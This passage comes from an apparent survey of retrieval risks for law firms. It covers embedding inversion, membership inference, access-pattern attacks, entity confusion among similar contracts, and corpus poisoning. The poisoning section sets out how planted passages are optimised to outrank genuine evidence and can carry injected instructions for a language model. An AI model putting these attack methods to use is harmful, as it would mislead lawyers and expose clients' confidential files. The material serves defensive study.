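*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares the main inversion attacks and concludes that all of them require either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and their embeddings. Anyone with an account for a commercial model has that access and can produce any number of pairs by submitting texts. *ALGEN* (2025) presents an attack that works with little leaked data and reports that earlier methods trained on 100,000 to 5 million samples. ZSinvert requires only the stolen vector and the ability to query the model.

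An attacker may not even need to know which model produced the stored embeddings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes vec2vec, a method that needs only a large set of vectors from the unknown model to learn how to translate them into the vectors of a model the attacker does have. This is possible because different embedding models arrange texts in similar patterns. For the most favourable pair of models, inverting the translated vectors revealed information about 80% of 50 Enron emails.

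Translation works only if the stolen set of vectors is large. In one test with 50,000 vectors, 81% of the translated vectors were closest to the correct match among 8,192 candidates. With 10,000 vectors, only 1% were. A firm-wide index easily holds 50,000 chunks, but an index for one small matter may not.

Raelijohn and colleagues also show how an outside attacker can identify the model behind a search tool without seeing any vectors. The attacker sends odd queries, such as random letters, and compares the documents that come back with those that each candidate model would retrieve from the same collection. This requires a copy of the collection and a list of candidates that includes the right model. An attacker could plausibly have both for a public case-law search, but this is much less plausible for a firm's private files.

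### Blurring or replacing the vectors

Adding a little random noise to each vector cut vec2text's reconstruction score to 13% of its original value, while search quality fell by 2%. The same noise barely affected ZSinvert. Seputis and colleagues instead rounded each number to 8 bits, which lowered vec2text's score by 24% to 68% across five datasets with almost no loss in search quality. They did not test rounding against ZSinvert, so a firm shouldn't rely on it yet.

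*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes having a language model write several questions that a document could answer, then storing the embeddings of those questions instead of the document's own. Inverting a stored embedding then yields a question. An attacker who knew about the defence still reached an average word-overlap score of 0.34 out of 1, and a question like "What indemnity cap did B accept?" would already reveal a good deal. The paper also dismisses one of the proposed secret transformations, multiplying every vector by a secret number, because an attacker can undo it by rescaling the vectors to a standard length.

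### Learning that a document is in the collection

Membership inference means finding out whether a particular document is in a collection. *SoK* lists it among the attacks on retrieval-augmented generation and notes that retrieval can make it easier, since an answer may depend on one unusual document. The attacker must already have the document or a close copy, and learns only whether the collection contains it.

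In legal work, the fact that a firm holds a document may itself be confidential. For example, if a company sends a rival a private letter threatening to sue, and can then establish that a certain law firm has the letter, it knows that the rival has probably consulted that firm. Knowing that a firm holds a public document, such as a Supreme Court decision, reveals much less because thousands of firms hold the same one.

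To check whether a particular letter is stored, an attacker who can use the search tool asks about a detail that appears only in that letter and sees whether the answer reflects it. An attacker with stolen vectors embeds the letter and looks for a near-perfect match, which requires the same embedding model and roughly the same chunk boundaries. A working permission filter blocks the first method, as long as the search tool responds identically to forbidden and missing documents. There seems to be no published estimate of how often either method succeeds on legal files.

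### Records that come up together

Encrypting the vectors prevents inversion by anyone without the key, but the server may still see which records each search returns. *More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called SAGE that exploits this access pattern. The attacker watches the server and sees only record identifiers, which can be meaningless codes as long as they stay the same across searches.

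For each pair of records, the attacker divides the number of searches that returned both by the number that returned at least one of them. If one record came up in searches 1 and 2 and another in searches 1, 2 and 3, their score is 2/3. Records on the same subject tend to have high scores with one another, so they form groups. To identify each group's subject, the attacker needs a list of possible subjects and must already know either the true subjects of a few records or the approximate share of each subject in the collection.

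The main tests used 2,000 searches that returned 100 records each. When given the subjects of 1% of the records, SAGE correctly labelled 84.3% of the rest in a collection of news articles with four categories, and 47.0% in a set of medical exam questions with 21. Always guessing the most common category would have scored 45.1% and 9.6%. When given only the approximate share of records in each category, SAGE scored 66.9% on the news articles but 7.3% on the medical questions, which is worse than guessing that way. On a real encrypted search system, the results with known subjects were almost the same, at 84.2% and 46.9%. Watching 100 searches was enough for SAGE to score 80.0% on the news articles.

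Zhang, He and colleagues did not test legal data, where the categories might be practice areas or matters. Limiting every search to one matter could help this attacker. Records from different matters would never be returned together, so each group would contain records from only one matter. Whoever runs the server could then estimate how many matters are active and which one has suddenly become busy. Identifying that matter would still require outside knowledge, such as a merger announcement that follows a week of heavy searching. Changing the record identifiers regularly weakens the attack, and some encrypted systems hide the access pattern completely, but they are slower and need more computing power.

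### Insiders, vendors and outsiders

A lawyer with an ordinary search account can't see vectors or server logs. Membership inference is the only one of these attacks that someone excluded from a matter by an ethical wall can use, and it works only if the permission filter has a flaw.

Database administrators and programmers can do much more. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) notes that Milvus, a vector database, protects data in storage and in transit but still returns readable vectors through its normal interface. The paper found no deployed product that searches encrypted vectors, though SAGE's tests included one working system. An administrator could copy the vectors without opening a file in the document management system, so the copying would not appear in that system's log. But administrators can usually read the text as well, so inversion adds something only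 where the firm has blocked their access to it.

Inversion is most realistic when a vendor does it. A company that hosts the vectors but not the text can run ZSinvert if it can query the embedding model, and the customer would see no sign of it. Feng and colleagues design their defence against this kind of host, which runs the service correctly but looks at what it stores. Contracts and reputation make such snooping unlikely at a large provider. A vendor that also computes the embeddings receives the text anyway, so inversion gives it nothing new unless it has deleted that text. Access patterns matter mainly when the host stores encrypted vectors, because a host with readable vectors can learn more by inverting them.

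An outsider has to break in or find a leaked key before inverting vectors or watching access patterns. Inverting a million stolen vectors at 30 seconds each would take almost a year on one graphics processor, but a thief who knows the embedding model can embed the words "settlement offer", rank the stolen vectors by similarity and invert only the closest few hundred. Membership inference is possible without a break-in or leaked key if the firm lets clients or opposing parties use its search tool, for instance in a shared document room for a deal.

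## Why do retrievers confuse similar parties, contracts and clauses?

Entity confusion, in which a search returns text about the wrong party, can happen within a single matter. Suppose a client is buying a business that has signed 362 non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), all of which are in the matter's file. The client's lawyer asks whether a certain company may develop similar products independently, and the search returns the independent-development clause from another company's NDA.

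### What happens to a name inside a vector

An embedding model computes a vector for each token in a chunk and then combines them into one vector for the whole chunk, often by averaging. Take a chunk of 100 tokens, of which 97 are standard wording and 3 are a party's name, and a second chunk from another contract that differs only in the name. As a simplification, let the standard wording contribute a vector s and the two names contribute n₁ and n₂, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The two chunks then have these vectors:

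0.97s + 0.03n₁ and 0.97s + 0.03n₂

The two chunks' cosine similarity is 0.97² / (0.97² + 0.03²), or about 0.999. Even for a query containing only the first party's name, their scores would differ by 0.03. In the example of the two indemnity caps, trivial differences in wording changed the score by 0.04, enough to cancel the effect of the name. Real models mix information between tokens before averaging, so a name may carry more or less weight than this.

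Later pages of a contract often say only "the Recipient", so chunks from those pages don't have even a party's name to set them slightly apart. Two chunks with the same wording then have identical vectors under any embedding model, and the search can only rank them arbitrarily.

### Rare names and shared names

*Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) found that DPR, an early embedding-based retriever, did well with famous names and much worse with rare ones. It compared DPR with BM25 keyword search by how often the answer appeared in the first 20 passages. On a standard set of Google users' questions, DPR scored 80.1% and BM25 64.4%. On EntityQuestions, a set of plain questions built for the study, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?", DPR scored 49.7% and BM25 72.0%. On the birthplace questions alone, DPR scored 25.4% and BM25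 75.3%.

Extra training on birthplace questions about other people raised DPR's score on those questions to 73.9%. Retraining only the part that embeds passages gave 72.8%, while retraining only the part that embeds questions gave 45.4%. The fault was therefore mostly in the stored vectors, and a firm with the same problem would probably have to re-embed its documents. The full retraining also lowered DPR's score on the Google questions from 80.1% to 62.8%.

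Shared names cause a different problem. In *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021) grouped people or things with the same name into what they called AmbER sets. One set contains Abe Lincoln the president and Abe Lincoln the trombonist. Each question, such as "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?", includes enough detail to identify the right one. They measured entity confusion, defined narrowly as the share of queries for which a document about a namesake outranked the right document.

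DPR confused people who share a name in 2.6% of queries about the best-known of them and 27.0% of queries about the others. For TF-IDF, an older keyword method, the figures were 27.9% and 76.1%. In a small study, human readers choosing among three documents made almost no mistakes.

Keyword search therefore helps when a party has a distinctive name, but it can do harm when two parties share a name. Law firms' files contain both kinds of party. Most of their clients are also more obscure than the subjects of Wikipedia articles, and both studies found obscure entities hardest.

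Embedding models newer than DPR have related problems. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) describes tests of such models on 3,024 image captions averaging only 31 tokens, so there was little other text to obscure a name. All the embedding models beat BM25 overall, but on queries for a single person, place, object or concept, BM25 did better than one small embedding model 40% of the time and worse 28% of the time.

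Training that small model on keywords raised its score on the captions from 79 to 89 out of 100 but lowered its score on video-title search from 70 to 62. On a query for the second season of the show *Alone*, a model trained this way could give too much weight to "Season 2" and too little to the title. The paper calls this trade-off the granularity dilemma. In a law firm, a model tuned to respond to every name and number might become worse at recognising an indemnity cap in unfamiliar wording.

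Including the party's name in the question can make a retriever return the wrong page. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of texts that differed in one controlled respect. The retrievers scored texts higher when they spelled a name exactly as the question did than when they used a variant, such as "US" for "United States". They also gave higher scores to short texts, texts that repeated the name, and texts with the relevant sentence at the start.

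A combined test paired a short text that repeated the name but lacked the answer with a text that had the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. Every model chose the text with the answer in fewer than 10% of 250 pairs. The test was deliberately unfair, but contracts contain similar pairs of passages. A cover page or signature block is short and repeats the party's name, while the clause that answers the question may be long and mention only "the Supplier".

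More specialised training can help where the text identifies the party. *Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution* (Narayana, Srivardhani and Konda, 2026) tested two popular embedding models on artificial records of people and companies, including two different companies called Horizon Technologies Limited, one in London and one in Manchester. A model passed a case if it placed a reworded record of the same person or company at least 0.10 closer to the original than a lookalike's record. After training on about 6,000 examples, one model's pass rate on 2,000 cases rose from 61% to 99% and the other's from 64% to 93%. The test records used new names but were made by the same methods as the training records, so results on a firm's real records would probably be lower. Every record also contained a name and an address, which many contract clauses do not.

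### Hundreds of nearly identical agreements

Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, measured this kind of confusion directly. They used LegalBench-RAG, a benchmark that links each question to the exact passages that answer it. Its four datasets are CUAD (general contracts), MAUD (merger agreements), ContractNLI (NDAs) and PrivacyQA (privacy policies of mobile apps). For each search they calculated the document-level retrieval mismatch (DRM):

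DRM = retrieved chunks from documents other than the right one / k

The study's basic system split documents into 500-character chunks and ranked them by cosine similarity. On the NDAs, in a pool of 362 documents, its DRM exceeded 95%, meaning that more than 95% of the chunks it retrieved came from the wrong document. Random selection would give a DRM of 361/362, or about 99.7%, so the system found the right agreement up to 18 times as often as chance.

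Part of the mismatch is unavoidable when k is large. An NDA of 10,000 characters yields 20 chunks, so a search that returns 64 chunks must take at least 44 of them, or 69%, from other documents. That minimum doesn't explain a rate above 95%, but it means DRM figures are comparable only at the same k and for documents of similar length.

One of the NDA questions asks whether Evelozcity's agreement lets the receiving party independently develop information similar to the confidential information. It does, in a clause exempting information that is "independently developed by or for the Recipient". But the basic system's first result was the heading of an agreement from another company, ROI Corporation. The heading probably ranked first because it shares the phrase "non-disclosure agreement" with the question, while the right clause contains neither that phrase nor the name Evelozcity.

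The question is also easier than many that a lawyer would ask, because it names the company and the type of document. A lawyer with the Evelozcity file open might type "Can they develop it independently?", which fits almost any NDA in the collection. No method of embedding the documents can identify from those words which agreement the lawyer means.

### Putting the document's identity into each chunk

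Reuter and colleagues propose summary-augmented chunking as a remedy. A language model first writes a summary of about 150 characters for each document, covering its main entities, purpose and legal topics. Software then splits the document into chunks as before and adds that summary to the start of every chunk before embedding it.

With 500-character chunks, the summary makes up 23% of the combined text, so the party's name could well affect the vector. The summary for Evelozcity begins "Non-Disclosure Agreement between Evelozcity and Recipient". With this summary included, the first result was the independent-development clause, one of the two passages that together answer the question.

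The method roughly halved DRM across the four datasets. With the preferred settings, DRM averaged 19.3% over seven values of k from 1 to 64, though the NDAs and privacy policies remained the most difficult. On average, the results still contained only 41.8% of the text that answered the question, and only 11.0% of the retrieved text was relevant. With 800-character chunks and the summary still at 150 characters, average DRM rose to 35.0%, perhaps because the summary then had less weight.

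The method needs only one extra call to a language model per document, but if the summary names the wrong party, every chunk of the document contains the mistake.

Two legal scholars helped write a more detailed prompt that told the model to extract what distinguishes one NDA from another, such as the parties, the definition of confidential information, the duration and the governing law. The resulting summaries would be more useful to lawyers but did not improve retrieval overall. For the Evelozcity question, the search found the right agreement but returned its opening page, which does not contain the answer.

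Reuter and colleagues suggest that the detailed summaries fit too narrow a range of questions, or that a small embedding model can't compress so much information into one vector, but they tested neither explanation. Another possibility is that the summary removes much of the right clause's advantage over the opening page. In the example, the longer expert summary mentions independent development and is at the front of every chunk, so every chunk of the agreement touches on the subject of the question.

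Finding the right document is not much use if the passage is wrong. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model received randomly chosen articles from the correct act. It cited the law correctly 37.7% of the time, compared with 47.0% when it received no text. The model had presumably learned some Polish law in training, and the irrelevant articles interfered with its use of that knowledge. It could not have learned the terms of a private NDA in training, so it would need the right passage to answer questions about them.

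Reuter and colleagues also added BM25 to see whether matching names exactly would help. All figures in the table are average percentages for chunks that already included summaries.

| Weight given to BM25 | DRM | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.29 | 11.03 | 41.80 |
| 25% | 19.11 | 10.57 | 42.54 |
| 50% | 18.45 | 9.54 | 41.47 |
| 75% | 18.18 | 8.23 | 36.56 |

BM25 lowered DRM by about one percentage point at most. Precision, the share of retrieved text that belongs to the answer, fell steadily as BM25's weight increased. Recall, the share of the answer that was retrieved, rose slightly at the lowest weight and dropped clearly at the highest. This makes sense because the summaries put the party's name in every chunk of its document, so matching the name identifies the document but doesn't help choose a passage within it. Reuter and colleagues left BM25 out of their main system.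 Their table does not show how BM25 would perform without summaries, when the name appears in only a few chunks.

Plain facts about a document may work as well as a written summary. Maniyar, Singh and Reddy (2026), in *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization*, tested several additions on merger agreements, privacy policies and Australian judgments. The document's name, its jurisdiction and a short summary of neighbouring chunks helped most, reducing DRM on all three collections. *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that, for company filings, the company and year helped most in identifying the right document, while section titles did not help with this. A law firm's document management system already holds many of these facts, so the firm could add them to chunks without using a language model to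 write anything.

### One name for two companies, two names for one

Including a party's name in every chunk helps only if the name identifies the party. In 2009 General Motors Corporation went bankrupt, sold most of its business to a new company and became Motors Liquidation Company. The buyer took the name General Motors Company. Contracts from 2005 and 2015 may therefore both say "General Motors" but bind different companies, and the whole dispute can be about which company owes a debt. Similarly, many court decisions are called *State v. Johnson* and can be told apart only by court, docket number and date.

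Parents and subsidiaries often cause the opposite problem, because their names may have nothing in common. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, tested whether software can find such links, like the one between Blue Aerospace LLC and its parent, HEICO Corp. The test used US government contract records in which suppliers report their ultimate parent. The best of five matching methods found every link when the subsidiary's name matched its parent's, but only 4.2% of links when the two names shared no distinctive word.

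A search for the nearest names in embedding space proposed only 2.89% of the ownership links between companies whose names share no word, and all seven search methods together proposed 6.8%. Ownership is recorded in company filings and can't be worked out from the names. Official records are not fully reliable either. Two versions of the same government registry listed substantively different parents for 18.5% of the 248 companies that Gupta could compare.

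Lawyers need the links between related companies for some tasks and must ignore them for others. A conflict check on HEICO should find work done for its subsidiary, Blue Aerospace. But a parent is generally not bound by its subsidiary's contracts, so a question about what HEICO promised should not return Blue Aerospace's promises as the answer. An embedding model that placed all companies in a group close together would help with conflict checks but cause errors on questions about one company's obligations.

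When a search returns texts about several parties who share a name, the language model may treat them as one party. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) gave models questions such as where "Judge Day" was born, together with documents about three judges of that name, born in Alabama, Ohio and Rhode Island. A complete answer had to match each judge with a state. Even with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 answered 58% of the questions completely. Current models probably do better, but no model can tell the judges apart if the retrieved chunks say only "the judge".

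Telling a model to refuse when the text does not answer the question is also a weak safeguard. Maniyar and colleagues tried this with a very small language model, which refused 87.3% of the time when the text came from an unrelated document, but also 53.2% of the time when the text was right. A clause from a near-identical NDA would be much harder to reject than an unrelated document because it appears to answer the question.

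### Clauses that differ by one word

Two clauses can have nearly the same wording but opposite legal effects. For *LexFlip*, Baral (2026) took sentences from two Quebec statutes, on car insurance and road safety, and changed each one just enough to alter its legal force. The edits included replacing *doit* (must) with *peut* (may), removing a negation, multiplying an amount by ten, and swapping the insurer and the insured. In the resulting 373 pairs, the two French sentences share about 93% of their words.

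Baral then measured how strongly different scoring methods react to the change:

margin = (m(s, s) − m(s, s′)) / (m(s, s) − m(s, u))

Here m is the similarity score, s the original sentence, s′ the edited one and u an unrelated sentence from the same statutes. A margin of 1 means the edited sentence scores no higher than an unrelated one, and a margin near 0 means the edit barely changes the score. For LaBSE, a multilingual embedding model, the average scores were 1.000 for identical sentences, 0.972 for edited ones and 0.292 for unrelated ones, so the margin is 0.028/0.708, or about 0.04.

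The other three embedding models did slightly worse, with margins between 0.024 and 0.034. A natural language inference model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, had a margin of 0.670. The average margin across all 13 scoring methods was 0.333 for removing a negation but only 0.035 for swapping insurer and insured. Swapping the parties in a contract clause such as "the Supplier shall indemnify the Customer" changes who bears the cost.

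The inference model may have done better partly because such models are trained on many examples with negations and words like "all" and "some". Baral also decided which edits change the law without asking lawyers to rate them.

LexFlip compares pairs of statements, whereas a search compares a question with passages, so a low margin does not translate directly into a failure rate. If a lawyer asks whether the supplier must give notice, a good search should return the relevant clause whether it says "shall" or "shall not". The risk arises when a file holds several versions of the same agreement. If there are ten drafts and the search returns five chunks, all five may come from superseded drafts, one of which says the opposite of the signed contract. A label showing which version the parties signed would prevent this more reliably than a better embedding. An inference model could also compare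 the retrieved clauses and flag contradictions, though LexFlip did not test it in that role.

### Better chunks, rerankers and identifiers

Chunks that follow a document's structure help retrievers find the right passage. *StrucChunk* (Singh, Tripathi and Singh, 2026) keeps each section whole where possible, even if it exceeds the normal chunk length by half. It starts each chunk with the section's place in the document, such as "GDPR > Chapter II > Article 6", and adds text from other sections that the section refers to. On 776 LegalBench-RAG questions, the first eight results contained 48.2% of the answer text, compared with 23.6% for the best alternative tested.

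That measure rewards finding both the right document and the right passage, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from less confusion between contracts. The paper also describes DRM as retrieving the wrong passage from a broadly relevant document, which differs from Reuter and colleagues' definition. It presents its method as a complement to summary-augmented chunking but does not yet combine the two.

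Rerankers have a mixed record. Singh and colleagues cite the original LegalBench-RAG study, in which a general-purpose reranker from Cohere reduced recall in the top 64 results from 61.1% to 47.5%. A reranker trained on legal text might do better. But if the chunk says only "the Recipient", a reranker has no more information about the party than the embedding model had. The chunk would also need to contain the summary or the party's name, and Reuter and colleagues list combining such chunks with reranking as future work.

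Identifiers address the confusion more directly. Software works out which company the question concerns, looks up that company's unique number and searches only documents with that number. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Amin, 2026) tested a related design on 508,714 chunks of US company filings describing business risks at 5,210 companies. On questions that a single document could answer, plain vector search passed 3 of 15 attempts. A system that first identified the company and then fetched its text by identifier passed all 15.

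An exact match on a name is not enough to tell people apart. Amin's third system, which wrote ordinary database queries, merged different people with the same surname and so produced all six of the experiment's confident false statements. The system that used identifiers made no such errors, but it used about 3.6 times as many tokens as the database system.

Amin tested only one model on 20 questions and did not include a vector search with a company filter, the design a law firm would most likely choose. Such a filter should bring DRM close to zero when a company has only one document in the collection. If the company has signed an NDA, an amendment and a renewal, the search can still confuse them.

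The identifiers also have to exist. Companies list their subsidiaries in the filings without official numbers, so Amin had to match them by name, which produced only 246 links in a collection with 200,869 subsidiaries. A law firm has reliable records of its own clients and opponents, but the 362 NDAs in an acquisition come without identifiers, so someone must extract each party's name and match it to a company.

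Neither spelling nor meaning is reliable on its own for matching names. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, notes that "Robert" and "Roberta" score 0.97 on a common measure of spelling similarity, while "Robert" and "Bob" score 0.50. Dasanaike's program, EnsembleLink, takes 30 candidates from an embedding search and 30 from a comparison of characters, scores them in several ways and picks the best. It can leave a name unmatched if no candidate scores above a threshold. A law firm would do well to set that threshold high and have a person check the doubtful cases. Filtering by the wrong identifier removes the right contract from the search completely, whereas a poor ranking may only move it down the list.

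## How can a planted document be made the nearest neighbour of many queries?

In corpus poisoning, someone who can add text to a collection deliberately causes search mistakes by writing a passage whose embedding lies close to those of questions lawyers are likely to ask. The attacker doesn't have to break into the search system or alter the embedding model, because the system indexes the planted passage along with everything else.

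### How hostile text gets into a legal collection

Lawyers routinely index documents written by people whose interests oppose their client's. In American civil litigation, each side hands over relevant documents in discovery, and the receiving firm loads them into a searchable database, sometimes hundreds of thousands at a time. In a deal, the other party sends drafts and adds documents to a shared document room. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) points out that contract-review software normally processes text written by an adversary. Public research tools index court filings, and some also index web pages, so anyone who files a brief or publishes an article may be able to add text to them.

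These routes are plausible, but there is little evidence that anyone has used them. Heimann and colleagues, who work at the contract-review company Ivo AI, know of few real cases of instructions planted in contracts. Poisoning through discovery or court filings seems to be undocumented. A lawyer who planted a fabricated document in discovery would risk severe sanctions, though a client's employee could do it without the lawyer knowing.

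Outside law, security researchers have shown that commercial products are vulnerable to planted documents. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes two demonstrations. Zenity Labs planted one document that made Microsoft 365 Copilot give false answers confidently. Noma Security embedded instructions in one shared Google Doc to make Google's Gemini search leak private emails and files.

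According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a planted text can change an answer only if the search returns it and the language model then relies on it over its own knowledge. An opponent in litigation may need only the first condition. Suppose a manufacturer has to hand over an email in which an engineer reports a defect. The other side's lawyer asks, "When did the company learn of the defect?", and the search returns ten chunks. If ten bland memos match the question better than the email does, the email ranks eleventh at best and the model never receives it, even if everything in the memos is true.

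*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same point in general terms, that a planted text among the top k displaces genuine evidence as well as influencing the answer. *ADMIT* (2025) measured the effect of adding planted passages in attacks on automated fact-checking systems that retrieved five passages for each claim. The third and fourth planted passages raised the attack's success rate by 5.0 and 3.1 percentage points, and the fifth, which made it possible to fill all five places with planted text, raised it by 15.5 points.

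The attacker may want a vague answer rather than a false one. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) describes planting one document to cause a "soft failure", which is less conspicuous than a refusal. In a review of 200,000 documents, a vague answer about the defect would probably attract less attention than a wrong date.

### Corpus poisoning as an optimisation problem

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, introduced the term and set out the basic method. The attacker collects n queries like those that users will probably ask and looks for the passage a with the highest average similarity to them:

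a = argmaxₐ′ (1/n) × Σ sim(qᵢ, a′)

If the similarity is a dot product, the average of the similarities equals the similarity to the average query:

(1/n) × Σ (qᵢ · a′) = q̄ · a′

Here q̄ is the average of the query vectors. The attacker therefore aims at this single point, even if no user's query lies exactly there.

However, the attacker can submit only text, and there is no simple way to write a passage with a chosen embedding. Zhong and colleagues started with an ordinary passage and changed one token at a time. They used the embedding model's gradients, which developers also use to train neural networks, to estimate how much each possible replacement would raise the passage's average similarity to the queries. Their software tried the most promising replacements, kept one if it helped, and repeated this thousands of times. To cover a wide range of queries, they first grouped similar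 queries together and made a passage for each group.

An attack counted as successful if a planted passage appeared in the first 20 results for a question not used to create it. With the retriever Contriever, one planted passage among 2.6 million succeeded for 84.2% of questions. With a version of DPR, the early retriever that did badly on rare names, one passage had no effect and 50 passages succeeded for 18.8%. With 500 passages, the attack succeeded for at least half the questions on every model tested.

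Fifty passages made from general questions also succeeded for 94.1% of questions in a financial collection, again with Contriever. An attacker may therefore not need to know the victim's field.

The finished passages were strings of unrelated words. When Zhong and colleagues kept a readable false message at the start, one passage succeeded for 11.7% of questions and ten for 59.6%. Anyone who opened such a document would see at once that something was wrong, but people may never open it, and a PDF can contain text that indexing software extracts but readers don't see.

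### Three questions and one planted passage

An invented example shows why one passage can outrank several genuine documents. Three questions have vectors that lie in a plane, at −20, 0 and +20 degrees. Each question has one genuine document that answers it. The document's vector is the question's vector tilted 25 degrees out of the plane, because a real document also contains things nobody asked about, such as dates, names and neighbouring clauses. Each document therefore has a cosine similarity of cos 25°, or about 0.91, with its own question.

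The attacker plants a passage whose embedding lies in the plane at 0 degrees. Its similarity to the three questions is 0.94, 1.00 and 0.94, so it ranks first for all three. The genuine documents rank lower because they also contain other content.

The average-similarity formula gives the same position for the planted passage. The three questions average out at 0 degrees, where the passage has an average similarity of 0.96. At +10 degrees the average would drop to about 0.95, and the passage would rank below the genuine document for the question at −20 degrees, with a similarity of only 0.87. In this example, a planted passage ranks above the genuine document for any question in the plane within 25 degrees of the passage.

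Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and there may be no sequence of words whose embedding is exactly at the centre of the attacker's questions. A collection may also contain a genuine passage that answers a question so directly that its embedding points in almost the same direction as the question's.

The example uses cosine similarity, but many retrievers use the plain dot product, which gives longer vectors higher scores. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, found that passages planted against Contriever had an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for ordinary passages. With these lengths in the example, the planted passage would rank first for every question whose vector is within almost 80 degrees of its own. For a newer retriever, Dragon+, the average lengths were 70.87 and 65.65, and the attack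 was much weaker. Scaling all vectors to the same length, as cosine similarity does, removes the advantage that comes from length but not the one that comes from direction.

### Hubs

The planted passage in the example is a hub, an item that is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many queries. Hubs also occur naturally in collections of high-dimensional vectors. If 10,000 queries each return 20 items from a collection of 5,000, an item appears 40 times on average, but some appear hundreds of times and others never. Natural hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data, where an attacker also wants to put a planted passage.

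In an image-search experiment cited by Habler and colleagues, one hub built from 100 random captions was the first result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries. Images are easier to adjust than text because pixels can be changed slightly, while changing text means replacing whole words.

### What the attacker has to know

Zhong and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the embedding model and has a sample of realistic queries. Later work has tried to relax these assumptions.

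Li and colleagues first ran the published code to check the original results. They also built a faster version that targets the average query directly, cutting the time per passage from about four hours to 15 minutes. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions queries for which one of 50 planted passages reached the first 20 results. These queries are real questions from Google users.

| Retriever | Original paper | Repeated | Faster version |
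|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Contriever, further trained on web searches | 80.9 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| ANCE | 34.3 | 34.5 | 43.4 |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 28.3 | 24.4 | 31.5 |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 18.8 | 7.0 | 12.0 |

The attack works, but its success depends heavily on the retriever. Passages made for one retriever also failed against most others, usually with a success rate of 0%. A firm therefore gets some protection if its vendor doesn't disclose the embedding model, although an outsider with a copy of the collection can sometimes identify the model from its search results.

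Li and colleagues made it easier to attack without the queries by replacing the average query with the average of a group of passages from the collection. Planted text amounting to 0.01% of the collection succeeded for more than 80% of queries on both Contriever models. One of the two collections had 8,674 passages, so 0.01% of it is a single passage. The attack had almost no effect on DPR or Dragon+.

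The attack in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and Kanoulas, 2025) also needs no knowledge of the queries. It takes a genuine document that already ranks well and produces a new text with almost the same embedding but few of the same words. On six datasets, the new text reached the first ten results for 32% to 50% of queries. Word substitution succeeded for 45% to 77%, but it took about four times as long on average and its output was easier to detect.

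A party in discovery is better placed than most attackers to use this attack. The manufacturer in the earlier example already has the engineer's email, so it could build decoys around it without guessing what the other side's lawyers will ask. The decoys would be meaningless, but they only need to take up places in the results. The manufacturer would still need to know which embedding model the other side uses.

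A narrow collection makes the queries easier to anticipate. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes false rules, planted in a policy database, that rank highly for every type of query its operators make. Lawyers working on an acquisition also ask fairly predictable questions about indemnities, termination, change of control and so on.

*UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacks many known queries at once. The researchers sort 500 queries into 100 groups of roughly equal size and write one text for each group. Part of each text is designed to get it retrieved, and the rest contains instructions for the language model, such as to send the user to a malicious website. The attacker needs to know the retriever but nothing about the collection. Across four collections, the largest with 47.8 million texts, an average of 93.2% of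 the queries returned a planted text and 81.2% produced the answer the attacker wanted.

Two 2026 papers used text that would arouse less suspicion. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) starts with the genuine passage that ranks first for a known query. Software changes several words at a time while keeping the text fluent, and a language model then adds a sentence with the false claim in a matching style. With one document planted per query, that document reached the top ten results for 84.6% of queries on a collection of 361,000 Wikipedia passages and 81.3% on 8.8 million web passages. The system endorsed the false claim for 57.5% and 54.8% of queries, respectively.

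Qian also tried documents made for Contriever on five other retrievers, including two commercial ones. They reached the first ten results for an average of 64.7% of queries, whereas the word-substitution attack barely transferred to other retrievers. Fluent documents probably transfer better because a passage on the right subject is a reasonable match under any good embedding model, while a string of unrelated words relies on the quirks of one model.

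In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker knows the queries but has no access to the victim's embedding model or language model. They plant ten documents per query, each mixing accurate and false text, and change some words so that the documents don't form a suspicious cluster. Against seven defences, the attack produced the chosen false answer for an average of 61% to 63% of questions on HotpotQA, whose questions require two facts. On two other collections, the average was 25% to 35%.

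| Attack | Knows the queries? | Knows the embedding model? | Is the text readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | A sample of similar ones | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues, version without queries | No, but has part of the collection | Yes | No |
| Li, Lupart and colleagues | No, but has a document to imitate | Yes | No |
| Geng and colleagues | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Qian | Yes | Yes, or a substitute with less success | Yes |
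| Jung and colleagues | Yes | No | In part |

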